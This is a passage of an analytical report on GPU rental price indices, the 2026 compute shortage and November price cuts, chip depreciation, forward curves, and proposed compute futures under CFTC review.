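| A | $2.00 | 4 | 1 |
| B | $2.50 | 2 | 0 |
| C | $3.00 | 2 | 2 |
| D | $3.50 | 1 | 1 |
| E | $4.00 | 1 | 1 |

The average price of a listed chip rises from $2.65 to $3.10, or 17%, and the median across sellers rises from $3.00 to $3.25. The five chips that customers rented cost $2.20 on average, so a transaction index would be 29% below Friday's average advertised price. When a cheap chip is rented, its price leaves the advertised list and enters the transaction record, which tends to push the two kinds of index apart even when no seller changes its price.

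Statistical offices handle a similar problem in consumer prices by comparing the same product in the same shop from month to month. In this example that method gives a change of zero, which correctly excludes the change in the mix if the question is whether sellers raised their prices. But a customer who needs three chips has to pay more on Friday than on Monday, so the change in the mix is useful information for measuring what buyers pay.

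Silicon Data designed one of its other indices to reflect changes in the mix of models customers use. The *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks the average price customers pay for AI tokens, so it falls when they switch to cheaper models, even if no model's price changes. It fell by about 18% in the week to 21 November 2026, which doesn't necessarily mean that any AI company cut its prices.

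Sarı's tracker contains a clearer case of the mix misleading readers. Its price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The group consists of Nvidia's B300 ($9.32), B200 ($7.99) and RTX 5090 ($0.72), and AMD's MI300X ($2.92). The $5.45 figure is the median, which here is the midpoint between the MI300X and the B200, and no chip in the group rents for close to that. The MI300X was probably the only one on general sale in October 2024. If so, the price of the one chip present throughout rose by about 38%, and the rest of the increase came from adding new chips to the group.

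### Slow prices and sold-out chips

Indices of advertised prices tend to react late because on-demand sellers change their prices rarely and in large steps. SemiAnalysis found that advertised prices often change only after contract prices have. Tunguz argues that spot prices move about 90 days before contract prices. Both could be right, because a seller can leave an advertised price unchanged for months, while spot prices change as people trade. But the one-year H100 contract price had already passed $2 in late January 2026, and the B200's spot price rose sharply only in March. This timing doesn't fit Tunguz's argument well, though the prices are for different chips.

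Error filters can add to the delay. Under the CF Benchmarks draft, the index drops a seller whose price moves by more than 33% at once. Suppose all the sellers charge $3.00, and one that has run out of chips raises its price to $4.05. The index would drop that seller for its 35% increase and readmit it only once its price was within 30% of the median, which would require the others to raise theirs to about $3.12. The filter is meant to catch mistakes, but it would also remove the first seller to raise its price sharply in response to a shortage.

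Sold-out chips are even harder to handle. An index can drop the seller, which changes the mix of sellers, or keep a price at which nobody can rent. The CF Benchmarks draft requires at least five sellers and republishes the last value if there are fewer, so the index could stop moving in a severe enough shortage.

The price that would balance supply and demand may be far above the one in the index. Suppose the index is $2.50 because sellers are charging that for their 100 chips, but customers want 150 at that price. If demand falls by roughly 1% for each 1% rise in price, the price has to reach $3.75 before everyone still willing to pay can get a chip. If demand falls half as fast, the price has to reach about $5.60.

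Availability therefore often shows scarcity sooner than price does, but it has to be measured carefully. On 5 November 2026, sellers confirmed stock for 30% of the H100 listings in Sarı's tracker, 15% of the B200 listings and 10% of the B300 listings. These low shares don't necessarily mean an acute shortage, because many other listings gave no stock status (84% for the MI300X), and a listing counts once whether the seller has eight chips or eight thousand.

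In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis tried to rent a small cluster of 64 H100s or H200s. Half the providers it asked were sold out, and most said that no chips of that generation were coming off contract. An index that recorded how many such requests succeeded each week, and how long customers had to wait, would measure scarcity better than any published index. Some of the demand it recorded would still be hoarding rather than real need.

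### The contracts that no index includes

Indices of advertised prices omit the largest deals. SpaceX, for example, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic without advertising any of its chips. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, believes that private agreements make up most of the value of the compute market, according to *Great Question. Let's Break It Down* (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026). SemiAnalysis's one-year index comes closest to these deals, but the labs' biggest contracts run for four or five years.

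This makes open-market prices a poor guide to what the average chip earns, and very sensitive to changes in the labs' demand. Suppose customers have reserved 80 of every 100 chips at fixed prices, and the labs then take five more. The total supply has not changed, but the number of chips left for everyone else has fallen by a quarter, from 20 to 15. If the open-market price rises 50% as a result, the average price of all the chips rises by only about 10%. An index that accurately tracks the open market can therefore exaggerate how much more expensive compute has become overall.

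### The interests of the index makers

Nearly all the index makers have other business in the same market. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals. Ornn runs an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of compute, its co-founder Wayne Nelms told theCUBE. Silicon Data's founder, Carmen Li, is also involved with a GPU marketplace, which she discussed in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to CME Group (2026), the exchange company that planned futures on Silicon Data's indices. Bank of America and Citi have also invested in Silicon Data.

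These ties have advantages, since a company that runs a marketplace can see real transactions that outsiders can't. But it also earns more when people trade more, and it has a reason to prefer a market that people worry about. Li recalled that in 2025 people asked her why anyone needed an index if prices were only going to fall. Research from these companies deserves the same caution. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for freely downloadable models keeps older Nvidia chips useful for longer, which would benefit the lenders and neoclouds that Ornn wants as customers.

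Sellers can also influence an index, and futures that settle on it would give them a reason to. In August 2026 the CFTC asked for comments on how to stop sellers from shifting an index by changing their advertised prices or moving capacity on or off a marketplace. It also asked whether any existing index is reliable enough for futures.

The CF Benchmarks draft tolerates prices up to 60% above the median. A seller with the maximum 25% weight whose price equals the median could therefore raise its advertised price by 30% in one hour and by another 23% in the next without setting off either filter, which would lift the index by about 15%. A seller with no chips left would lose no customers by doing this. A transaction index would be harder to move because somebody would have to pay the higher price, though two cooperating companies could rent chips to each other.

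### Which index suits which question

| Question | Best measure |
|---|---|
| What will a start-up pay for H100s for a year? | SemiAnalysis's survey |
| What are customers paying for short rentals this week? | A transaction index, such as Ornn's |
| What would a new customer pay today without negotiating? | The median of advertised prices, such as Sarı's |
| What does compute cost at a company that has to use a hyperscaler? | Silicon Data's hyperscaler series, minus any negotiated discount |
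| Have sellers raised their prices? | Changes at the same sellers for the same chip |
| What do frontier labs pay? | Company filings and the few contracts with published terms |

None of these indices measures scarcity on its own. The closest substitute is the one-year contract price, read together with the share of requests that sellers can fill. If contract prices rise while on-demand chips sell out, as in early 2026, a shortage is by far the most likely explanation. If advertised prices rise while chips are easy to find, the cheaper sellers may have dropped out of the sample. Falling contract prices and plentiful chips would be good evidence that a shortage had ended, even if advertised prices hadn't fallen yet.

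## What GPU rents did from 2023 to the end of 2026

GPU rents fell through 2024 and most of 2025, then rose for about a year. By late November 2026 they were falling again but were still far above their spring level. The best records are SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price for the H100 for the start of the rise, and Ornn's prices for completed short rentals for its end.

### The 2023 shortage and the fall that followed

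In 2023, many more companies wanted H100s than could get them. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers used the shortage to widen their profit margins, and server prices jumped. Few public rent figures go back to 2023. Silicon Data's daily index began in May 2025, and SemiAnalysis, which has tracked rents since 2023, shared its figures only with paying clients until 2026.

In early 2026, some customers renewed H100 contracts at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. If that rate was close to the market rate for a one-year contract, which SemiAnalysis put at $2.00 to $2.70 an hour in March 2026, a long H100 contract cost about as much in the first shortage as in the second. These customers may not be typical, though, since sellers would be most willing to keep the old rate where it was already high.

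By 2025 supply had caught up, and neoclouds were cutting prices to fill idle machines. SemiAnalysis's price for a one-year H100 contract reached its low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, and most people in the industry expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's Blackwell generation spread. Dylan Patel puts the cost of owning and running an H100 over five years at $1.40 an hour, so a contract at the October price earned only 30 cents an hour above that cost.

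### Prices beside other signs of scarcity

Rents fell while machines stood idle, so in 2025 rents were a fair guide to chip scarcity. The 2026 record is harder to interpret. The table lists prices alongside signs of scarcity that don't come from a price index.

| When | Rents per GPU-hour | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year H100 contract at $1.70 (SemiAnalysis) | Neoclouds have spare machines |
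| Late January 2026 | One-year H100 contract above $2 (SemiAnalysis) | Customers are taking the last spare machines |
| Early March | B200 at $2.31 (Ornn) | Hardly any H100s, H200s or B200s left at any contract length |
| Late March | One-year H100 contract at $2.35 or more (SemiAnalysis) | New Blackwell machines about three months away, and Anthropic limits usage |
| Late April | B200 at $4.95 (Ornn) | CoreWeave's minimum contract is three years instead of one |
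| Late May to early August | H100 at $2.64, then $2.69 (Ornn) | Anthropic has lifted some limits |
| Early September | H100 at $3.28, B200 at $6.75 (Ornn) | Nebius says it could sell all its 2027 capacity |
| 8 November | B200 peaks at about $9.95 (Ornn) | Companies' spending on AI tokens has barely grown since July |
| 23 November | B200 at $9.07 (Ornn) | SpaceX needs a new tenant for 50,000 H200s |

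In the winter, the contract price rose before the shortage was obvious. It was up about 18% by late January, when customers could still find some machines, and it rose another 15 to 20% by late February. Anthropic's usage limits came about two months after the price passed $2. Demand must have risen even earlier. SemiAnalysis noticed stronger demand for H100s in late 2025, but no public series shows how much of the neoclouds' capacity was rented.

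The March figure probably understates how far the price rose. If the price was a little above $2 in late January, the February increase took it to about $2.35. SemiAnalysis expected another 15 to 20% by the end of March, which would have brought it to roughly $2.70 to $2.80.

Prices for short rentals reacted much later, so Ornn's index did not show the first two months of the shortage. Its B200 price was still $2.31 in early March, when SemiAnalysis was finding almost nothing to rent, and then more than doubled in six weeks. One explanation is that on-demand sellers don't raise their prices until long after their machines have filled up. SemiAnalysis also deals mostly with customers who want whole clusters, and a small customer may still have been able to find a few chips. At about the same time, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon.

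Rents then levelled off. Ornn's H100 price hardly changed between late May and early August, and its B200 price rose by only about a quarter in the four months after late April. Rationing eased at about the same time. When Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1 on 6 May, it also lifted its five-hour usage caps for most paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). The deal gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and may have helped to cause the lull in rents, because a lab with a large new cluster has less need to compete for chips elsewhere.

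During this lull, Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) reported the view of Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, that demand for compute was at least five times supply. That is hard to reconcile with flat rents. If demand falls by 1% for each 1% rise in price, rents would have to rise at least fivefold to bring demand down to supply. A ratio like Singh's means little without a price, since people would find uses for almost any amount of compute if it were cheap enough.

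Rents began to climb again in August. 정 reported that Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month to 7 September, with large swings. According to Scott, Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $2.95 in May to $4.50 in October, and for a B300 from $6.10 to $9.50. Most of Nebius's customers have contracts, so these increases affect only part of its business.

The other evidence for the autumn is mixed. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term compute in the third quarter than under its long contracts, which suggests scarcity. But spending on AI tokens by Ramp's customers almost stopped growing after July, rising only 1.65% in October. Growth slowed first among the 1% of customers that spend the most, which account for about 80% of the total. Ornn's B200 price rose about 60% between late August and its peak on 8 November. If Ramp's customers are typical, demand weakened two or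 three months before rents did.

Spending can mislead here, however, because token prices were falling. According to Ornn figures reported by SpaceX资讯, Anthropic's average token price fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million between late August and late November. At half the price, the same spending buys about twice as many tokens, all of which the chips have to process.

### Why rents rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes most of the price increase to demand from AI agents and coding tools. An agent may call a model hundreds of times to finish one task, and a user can run several agents at once. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in the first quarter of 2026, just as contract prices began to climb sharply. Image and video generators such as Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance also added to demand, as did freely downloadable models, which companies run on rented chips.

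SemiAnalysis also argues that rents could rise a long way before customers cut back, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. Even if that is true of the average task, the next task a company automates may return less. A programmer who saves an hour with an agent will pay much more for it, but a company that has already automated its most valuable work may not pay much more to automate the rest. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, thinks this has started to happen. He thinks much of what companies do with AI doesn't need a smarter model, so when token prices fall, use no longer grows enough to make up for the drop.

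Falling token prices also limit what companies can pay for chips. Ornn's B200 price rose 48% from late August to late November, while Anthropic's average token price fell 49%. A company that paid the higher rent and sold tokens at the lower price would need about 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to keep its margin. Better software can provide some of that increase, and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models that need less computing. But if efficiency gains slow, rents have to fall or token prices have to rise.

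More expensive parts are another possible cause. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were four and five times higher in early 2026 than a year before, and that server makers raised their prices by much more than the added cost. Liu reported in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that many cloud providers responded by raising their own prices.

This can't directly explain a higher rent for a chip that its owner installed in 2023. The owner has already paid for the memory, and would already have charged more if customers had been willing to pay. Even for a new machine the effect is limited. If hardware made up all of the $1.40 an hour that Patel gives for an H100, a 25% rise in server prices would add 35 cents, while the one-year contract price rose 65 cents between October and March.

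Higher server prices raise rents more by reducing the number of new machines installed. Some operators postponed or cancelled clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return, according to SemiAnalysis, and customers who had counted on those machines looked for others. Late data centres have the same effect, because labs waiting for them keep renewing their leases on old H100s. The drop in rents in November, when Anthropic's capacity from Microsoft began to arrive, also fits this explanation.

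Some of the demand came from fear of missing out on chips. Neoclouds that expected prices to rise bought hardware early, and on-demand customers kept machines they might otherwise have returned. Both behaviours raise prices further, which encourages more of the same, and both tend to reverse quickly when prices stop rising.

Tighter credit might also have pushed up rents. Lenders have reportedly cut the share of a chip's cost that they will finance from 80% to 50%. A start-up with $20 million of its own money could once buy $100 million of chips, but now it can buy only $40 million and has to rent any others it needs. Neoclouds face the same limit, so more companies would want to rent chips and fewer could buy chips to rent out.

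It isn't clear that lenders tightened credit before rents rose sharply. Lenders would also lend less if they expected rents to fall, because rents repay the loans. When credit visibly tightened in November 2026, rents were falling. Tighter credit could still push rents up, since a loan refused in November affects chips that would have come into service months later. But credit probably affects who owns the chips more than it affects the price of using them.

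The weakest explanation is that new AI models push up the price of the newest chips. The evidence is that jumps in Ornn's B200 price since September 2025 have coincided with major releases or closely followed them. New models do need more memory, which the B200 has, but releases are so frequent that the pattern could easily be chance. If the labs together release a major model every two weeks on average, at random times, there is a 78% chance that at least one release falls in the three weeks before any given jump.

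The individual cases are weak evidence on whether model releases raise GPU rents. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, after most of the doubling in Ornn's B200 price had already happened. In November 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released major models, yet the B200's premium over the H200 shrank to 28 cents an hour and didn't widen again until February. A proper test would compare weeks with a release to weeks without one, over many more releases, and decide in advance how long after a release a jump still counts.

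On this evidence, demand from agents probably started the rise, and delayed machines made it larger. The two effects are hard to separate because they happened in the same months. A survey of who rented the last available H100s in January and February would help, since start-ups would point to demand from agents and labs waiting for late clusters would point to the delays.

### How an old chip can gain value

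The H100's rent rose although newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Newer chips limit the price of old ones only when they are plentiful. If anyone could rent a B200 for $3 an hour, and it did 2.5 times the work of an H100, nobody would pay more than $1.20 an hour for an H100 to do work that either could do. When B200s are sold out, customers who would have preferred them compete for H100s, and the H100's rent can rise to whatever their work is worth.

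In early September, Ornn's price was $3.28 for the H100 and $6.75 for the B200, or about $2.70 per H100-equivalent. Customers were therefore paying about 20% more per calculation on the older H100. Some may have wanted a small machine or had software already tuned for the H100, but such a gap would probably not last if B200s were easy to get.

Better open models also raise the value of any chip that can run them, even an old one. Ornn compared eleven open (freely downloadable) models with eight closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open model finished a task at about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. Running an open model on rented chips cost $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens if the chips were always busy. At a quarter of full use the cost would be four times as high, so running open models this way helps companies with steady work much more than those with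 occasional work.

When rents rise, the owner's earnings after running costs rise by a larger percentage, because the cost of running the chip stays the same. If electricity, space and staff cost $0.50 an hour for each H100, the owner keeps $1.20 at a rent of $1.70 and $1.85 at a rent of $2.35. A 38% higher rent therefore leaves the owner with 54% more. Higher rents also keep the chip worth running for longer. If rents fell by 30% a year, they would drop below the running cost after about 3.4 years from $1.70, and after about 4.3 years from $2.35.

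### The argument over depreciation

A company's profit depends partly on how long it expects its chips to stay useful, because depreciation spreads their cost over those years. A company that buys 100,000 H100s for $2.5 billion records a cost of $417 million a year if it expects to use them for six years, and $833 million a year if it expects three. Choosing six years instead of three therefore raises its profit by $417 million a year for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

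In 2025 the investor Michael Burry, a short seller who makes money when share prices fall, accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming overly long lives for their AI chips. Many analysts agreed at the time and criticised cloud companies that assumed a six-year life. Rents were falling, and Nvidia was bringing out a much better chip every year or two.

The 2026 rents gave his opponents several arguments. Ornn said that customers were paying more for the H100 when a normal depreciation model would have it losing value. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the company's chips durable, productive assets in high demand from renters. SemiAnalysis pointed to customers renewing H100 contracts for several more years. CoreWeave's contract for a chip from 2020 runs into 2029, so that chip would earn money for about nine years.

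All three stand to gain if people believe that chips last, and most of this evidence comes from a shortage. A chip that rents well because nobody can get a newer one may be worth little once newer ones are plentiful. The 2026 prices are evidence against a very short life, because the earliest H100s were about four years old and still in demand. They are much weaker evidence about the chips that companies bought in 2026, which will be four years old in 2030, when supply may be quite different.

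Rents in October 2025 are a better test, since the market then had spare machines. The one-year contract price was still above Patel's $1.40, so an owner who expected to use an H100 for five years was covering its costs. But the margin was thin, and the chip had to keep renting at about that price in its fourth and fifth years. A five-year life was therefore plausible before the shortage, while a six-year life depended on later events.

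Burry's complaint is also about accounts, and a good year for rents doesn't settle whether the accounts are right. That depends on whether the rent a company can expect from its old chips over the rest of their lives, after running costs, covers the value it still records for them. Three years into a six-year depreciation schedule, an H100 that cost $25,000 is still on the books at $12,500. If running costs are $0.50 an hour, a chip rented all year would earn $10,500 after those costs at the low price of October 2025, and $16,200 at the March 2026 price. Either would recover the recorded value fairly quickly. However, those earnings also have to pay for the server and the network, which aren't included in the $25,000, and an owner can't keep every chip rented all year.

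The risk is greatest for smaller neoclouds that own older chips, have few long contracts and borrow against their hardware. When rents fall, these companies earn less from their chips and can borrow less against them.

### The price cuts of November 2026

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, traced the reports of SpaceX's price cuts and the returned H200s to a note that SemiAnalysis sent to clients on 24 November. According to The Information, which Parekh quotes, SemiAnalysis wrote "we are starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown". Cailian Press covered the note within two days, 自由時報 on the 27th, and 凤凰网, by way of an American technology site, on the 29th. All of these reports depend on SemiAnalysis's information, so their agreement adds no evidence.

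According to the note, SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Rents had still been rising a few weeks earlier, when SemiAnalysis last updated its model of the market.

Ornn's index gives a separate view, since it uses completed rentals. It had already turned by the time SemiAnalysis wrote to its clients.

| Chip | Peak price (approximate) | Date of peak | Price on 23 November | Fall |
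|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $14.30 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | $9.95 | 8 November | $9.07 | 9% |
| H200 | $7.77 | 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |

So the index didn't follow SpaceX's cut. If anything, SpaceX followed the market, since its old asking price was about 40% above Ornn's late-November price for the B300 and its new one is close to that price. Even after the fall, the H200 cost 43% more to rent than in early September and the B200 34% more, so prices had lost only part of their autumn increase.

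The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks, with sellers holding unsold servers. Unsold servers are a useful sign of oversupply because they don't depend on a rental index. They would also be an early sign, since a server that nobody has bought can't yet have affected the rental market.

Part of the change may come from labs moving out of short rentals. Long contracts tie up most chips, so open-market rents can fall sharply when labs return a fairly small number of them, and rise sharply when labs buy more. SemiAnalysis also expects more chips to reach American customers because of a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres. That would lower American rents even if world demand for compute did not fall.

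Elon Musk gave a different account on 28 November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reported that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising, in some cases a lot, for tightly connected clusters of the kind labs use for training. Musk said SpaceX's average price per chip was going up and that Google wanted to rent more.

Both accounts could be true, because the SemiAnalysis note described cuts only for small clusters. Suppose a tenth of SpaceX's chips are in small clusters at $15 an hour and the rest are in large ones at $11. If the small-cluster price falls to $11, the average still rises as long as the large-cluster price goes up by more than 4%. The average would also rise if SpaceX added enough newer chips that rent for more, even if it charged less for every chip it already had.

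Musk has a lot of chips to rent out in 2027, so he has a reason to discourage talk of a glut. But if he is right about large clusters, Ornn's index would miss the part of the market where compute is still scarce, because it covers short rentals. The labs' contract prices would show that scarcity, but most of them are secret.

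## Forward prices and compute futures

Rental indices describe what compute costs now, but a lab deciding whether to reserve capacity for 2028 wants to know what it will cost then. A forward price, agreed today for compute to be delivered later, would show what other buyers and sellers expect. In the earlier example of a gigawatt that rents for $12 billion a year, the lab did better to wait unless next year's price was above $18 billion. With a reliable forward price for next year, the lab could check whether the market expected the price to pass that threshold.

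Forward prices would also help outsiders judge how long a shortage will last. A post at CFA UK, a British society of investment professionals, suggests reading them alongside spending on data centres. If companies keep building quickly and forward prices stay high, traders expect demand to absorb the new capacity. If forward prices fall while building speeds up, traders expect the shortage to ease.

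### Why today's rent doesn't set the forward price

For a commodity that can be stored, the forward price is roughly today's price plus the cost of storage and interest. Suppose oil costs $70 a barrel, storing it for a year costs $5, and the $70 could earn 5% elsewhere, or $3.50. The one-year forward price can't go much above $78.50. If it were $85, a trader could buy oil now, store it, sell it forward and make $6.50 a barrel with almost no risk. Enough traders would do this to close the gap.

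A GPU-hour can't be stored, so a trader can't buy one in December and deliver it in June, as Yang points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. June rents can therefore be far above or below December's. Electricity has the same problem, and the CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites it as a precedent.

For goods like these, the forward price is the price people expect plus a risk premium, which can be negative. Suppose H100 rents next June are equally likely to be $2 or $4 an hour, so the expected rent is $3. A neocloud that couldn't repay its loans at $2 might agree to $2.80 now to be safe, even though it expects $3. If the labs are more worried about $4 than the neoclouds are about $2, they might bid the forward price up to $3.20.

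Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, borrows Bessembinder and Lemmon's 2002 model of electricity prices, in which the forward premium depends on how much demand varies and on whether sudden price jumps are more likely than sudden falls. Compute buyers also face the risk that the seller goes bankrupt. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) includes this risk in its treatment of reservations, along with the fairly predictable schedule on which newer hardware makes a chip obsolete. A financially weak neocloud may have to offer a lower price for next year's capacity even if everyone expects rental prices to hold steady.

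### What the published curves show

A forward curve plots forward prices for a series of future dates. Silicon Data launched one in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and it covers the H100, A100 and B200 up to 36 months ahead. Silicon Data calculates the curve from the rents customers pay for contracts of different lengths. If a six-month contract costs $3.00 an hour and a twelve-month contract $2.70, the customer is in effect paying 2 × $2.70 − $3.00 = $2.40 an hour for the second six months. If the twelve-month contract costs $3.20, the second six months cost $3.40 an hour and the curve slopes upward.

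When Silicon Data launched its GPU forward curve, long contracts were not much cheaper than on-demand rentals and some cost more, according to SalesTechStar's *Silicon Data Unveils First GPU Forward Curve*. That implies a roughly flat or slightly rising curve, which gave little indication that Ornn's B200 price would double between late April and early November. A curve drawn in autumn 2025, when most of the industry expected rents to keep falling, would probably have sloped down just before rents rose.

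Kalshi, an exchange best known for bets on events, publishes forward price curves for the B200, H200 and A100. It derives them from its customers' trading on weekly and monthly chip prices, according to Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves*. Actual bets are better evidence than a calculation from rental contracts if enough money is at stake, but the amount on Kalshi is unclear, and a few small trades could distort a curve.

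Other signs suggest rents will fall. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses a Meta board member's view that compute is "backwardated", meaning forward prices are below today's. SpaceX's November offer of H200s for early 2027 was 23% below Ornn's price for immediate rental. Some of that gap is probably a discount for a very large block of chips, and SpaceX needed a tenant quickly. Anthropic's long contracts were also cheaper than its short-term compute, though it may have signed them before rents jumped.

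The forward curve was about flat in spring and probably sloped down by late autumn. The evidence for the autumn slope is weak because it comes from a few deals and one person's opinion.

Meta may have reason to buy so much compute now even if its leaders expect it to get cheaper. MBI Deep Dives argues that backwardation matters most to a company whose business is renting out chips, and is a poor guide to what chips are worth to a company that uses them. This argument holds only if a year's use is worth more than the saving from waiting. If a chip rents for $6 an hour now and $5 next year, a lab that earns $9 an hour from it loses $3 for every hour it waits and saves nothing on the hours that follow.

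### The planned futures

A future is a standardized forward contract traded on an exchange. CME Group (2026) announced plans for compute futures on 12 May. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes one contract for the H100 and one for the B200, based on Silicon Data's indices of on-demand rents at neoclouds. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month (365 × 24 / 12). A one-cent change in the hourly price changes a contract's value by $7.30, and traders can choose any month up to 36 months ahead.

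Compute futures settle in cash, based on the difference between the index and the agreed price, and no chips are delivered. The main alternative is a private forward contract for real machines, which has to describe them in detail. Carmen Li of Silicon Data told theCUBE that customers of Compute Exchange, the GPU marketplace, specify the region, processor, memory, disks and network as well as the chip.

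Other exchanges plan contracts on different indices:

| Exchange | Index provider | Prices behind the index | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | On-demand rents at neoclouds | Missed its launch date of 5 October |
| ICE | Ornn | Completed spot rentals | Announced in May |
| Nodal | Compute Desk | Rents for H100s, H200s and Blackwell chips | Seeking approval in November |
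| Architect | Compute Desk | Private rentals and offers, adjusted for location and configuration | Seeking approval in November |

ICE's contract settles on the average of the index over a period, according to daily.dev's *ICE plans GPU compute futures with Ornn index partner*. This suits a customer who uses chips every hour of the month. If the index is $3 for 29 days and $4 on the thirtieth, the average is only $3.03. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nodal announced its plan on 3 September.

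The choice of exchange could matter a good deal to a buyer. In spring 2026, Ornn's B200 price rose far faster than Silicon Data's, so a hedge on Ornn's index would have paid much more.

### A worked hedge

Suppose an AI company will need 1,000 H100s next June, and its supplier's rent and the June future are both $3.00 an hour. The company will use 1,000 × 730 = 730,000 GPU-hours, so it buys 1,000 contracts. On these contracts, it gains $730,000 for each dollar the index rises above $3.00 and loses the same amount for each dollar the index falls below that price.

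| By June | Rent bill | Result on futures | Total cost | Cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index and own rent both rise $1.00 | $2,920,000 | +$730,000 | $2,190,000 | $3.00 |
| Index rises $1.00, own rent rises $1.50 | $3,285,000 | +$730,000 | $2,555,000 | $3.50 |
| Index and own rent both fall $1.00 | $1,460,000 | −$730,000 | $2,190,000 | $3.00 |
| Index falls $1.00, own rent stays the same | $2,190,000 | −$730,000 | $2,920,000 | $4.00 |

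When the company's rent moves with the index, it pays $3.00 whether the index rises or falls. When its rent rises by 50 cents more than the index, it pays another $365,000. Traders call this mismatch basis risk. In the last row, basis risk leaves the company worse off than if it had not hedged.

Basis risk is likely to be large for compute, because rents differ so much between sellers. Performance also varies, even for the same chip. Silicon Data found differences of as much as 38% among rented GPUs, according to Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy*. In Xing's simulations, futures on AI tokens cut the volatility of a company's compute costs by 62% to 78% when demand surges. But the simulations model a token market, so they don't show how closely any real company's rent would follow a GPU index.

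The company in the example also needs cash before June, because exchanges collect losses as prices move. If the future falls by a dollar in March, the company pays up to $730,000 then but doesn't benefit from lower rent until June.

A hedge like this also provides only cash, not chips. If every seller is full in June, the company can't rent 1,000 H100s at any price near the index. The index may also lag behind the shortage, as Ornn's did in early 2026, and then the futures might pay nothing. Cash-settled futures therefore give little help to a lab that reserves early because it fears capacity will run out.

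### The regulator's review

An American exchange can list a new future by certifying that the contract follows the rules or by asking the CFTC for approval. Either way, it may list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. CME announced in August that it would launch compute futures on 5 October, subject to review.

The CFTC issued its request for comment eight days later, on 19 August, but proposed no rules. It said compute may not yet be standardised, interchangeable and widely traded enough to support a futures market, and asked whether it should allow a contract that settles on prices it can't check. It also asked about protecting small investors and about perpetual futures, which never expire. Comments were due by 20 October, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026), so CME's launch date fell two weeks before the deadline.

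The delay doesn't mean the agency opposes the idea. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said the United States couldn't win the AI race without a strong derivatives market for compute, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Bautzer's *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026) reports that Terry Duffy, CME's chief executive, questioned why CME's contract needed a long review when Kalshi already offered something similar.

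CME did not get approval in time for October (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). A separate CFTC review of two rental futures, probably CME's, ran until 9 November (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). By late October the agency had received more than 100 responses to its request (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). Nodal and Architect were still seeking approval on 18 November (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026). By early December there was no public sign that CME, ICE, Nodal or Architect had started trading, so the published curves are not based on trades on those exchanges.

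### Objections and replies

Chips go out of date much faster than oil or wheat. A CME contract on the H100 can run 36 months ahead, when the oldest H100s will be about seven years old. Few sellers may still offer them by then, and the index could depend on a handful of prices. Supporters can reply that obsolescence is a reason to hedge, since a neocloud that has sold futures is protected if a better chip arrives early and the neocloud's rental prices fall. Exchanges can also add contracts for new chips, but each one splits trading across more products. A contract on a single chip is unlikely to last ten years, while CME's pork belly futures lasted from 1961 to 2011.

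Another worry is that Nvidia, as the largest supplier, decides what its chips cost, who gets them and when the next generation ships, so one announcement could move every forward price. Oil futures have worked for decades even though a cartel of exporters influences the price, and buyers who fear Nvidia's decisions have more reason to want protection. Dozens of cloud companies set rents, so Nvidia affects them only indirectly. But Nvidia would still know about its announcements before any trader.

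The most serious objection is that the indices are thin and easy to influence. A trader with 10,000 contracts gains or loses $73,000 for every cent the index moves. Even an index of completed rentals could be distorted. David Wender of Symmetric Research, a start-up that helps banks value data centres, told Transformer that a cloud company could report a high GPU price and secretly discount storage in the same deal. The customer would pay less, while the reported price would make the company's chips look more valuable to its lenders.

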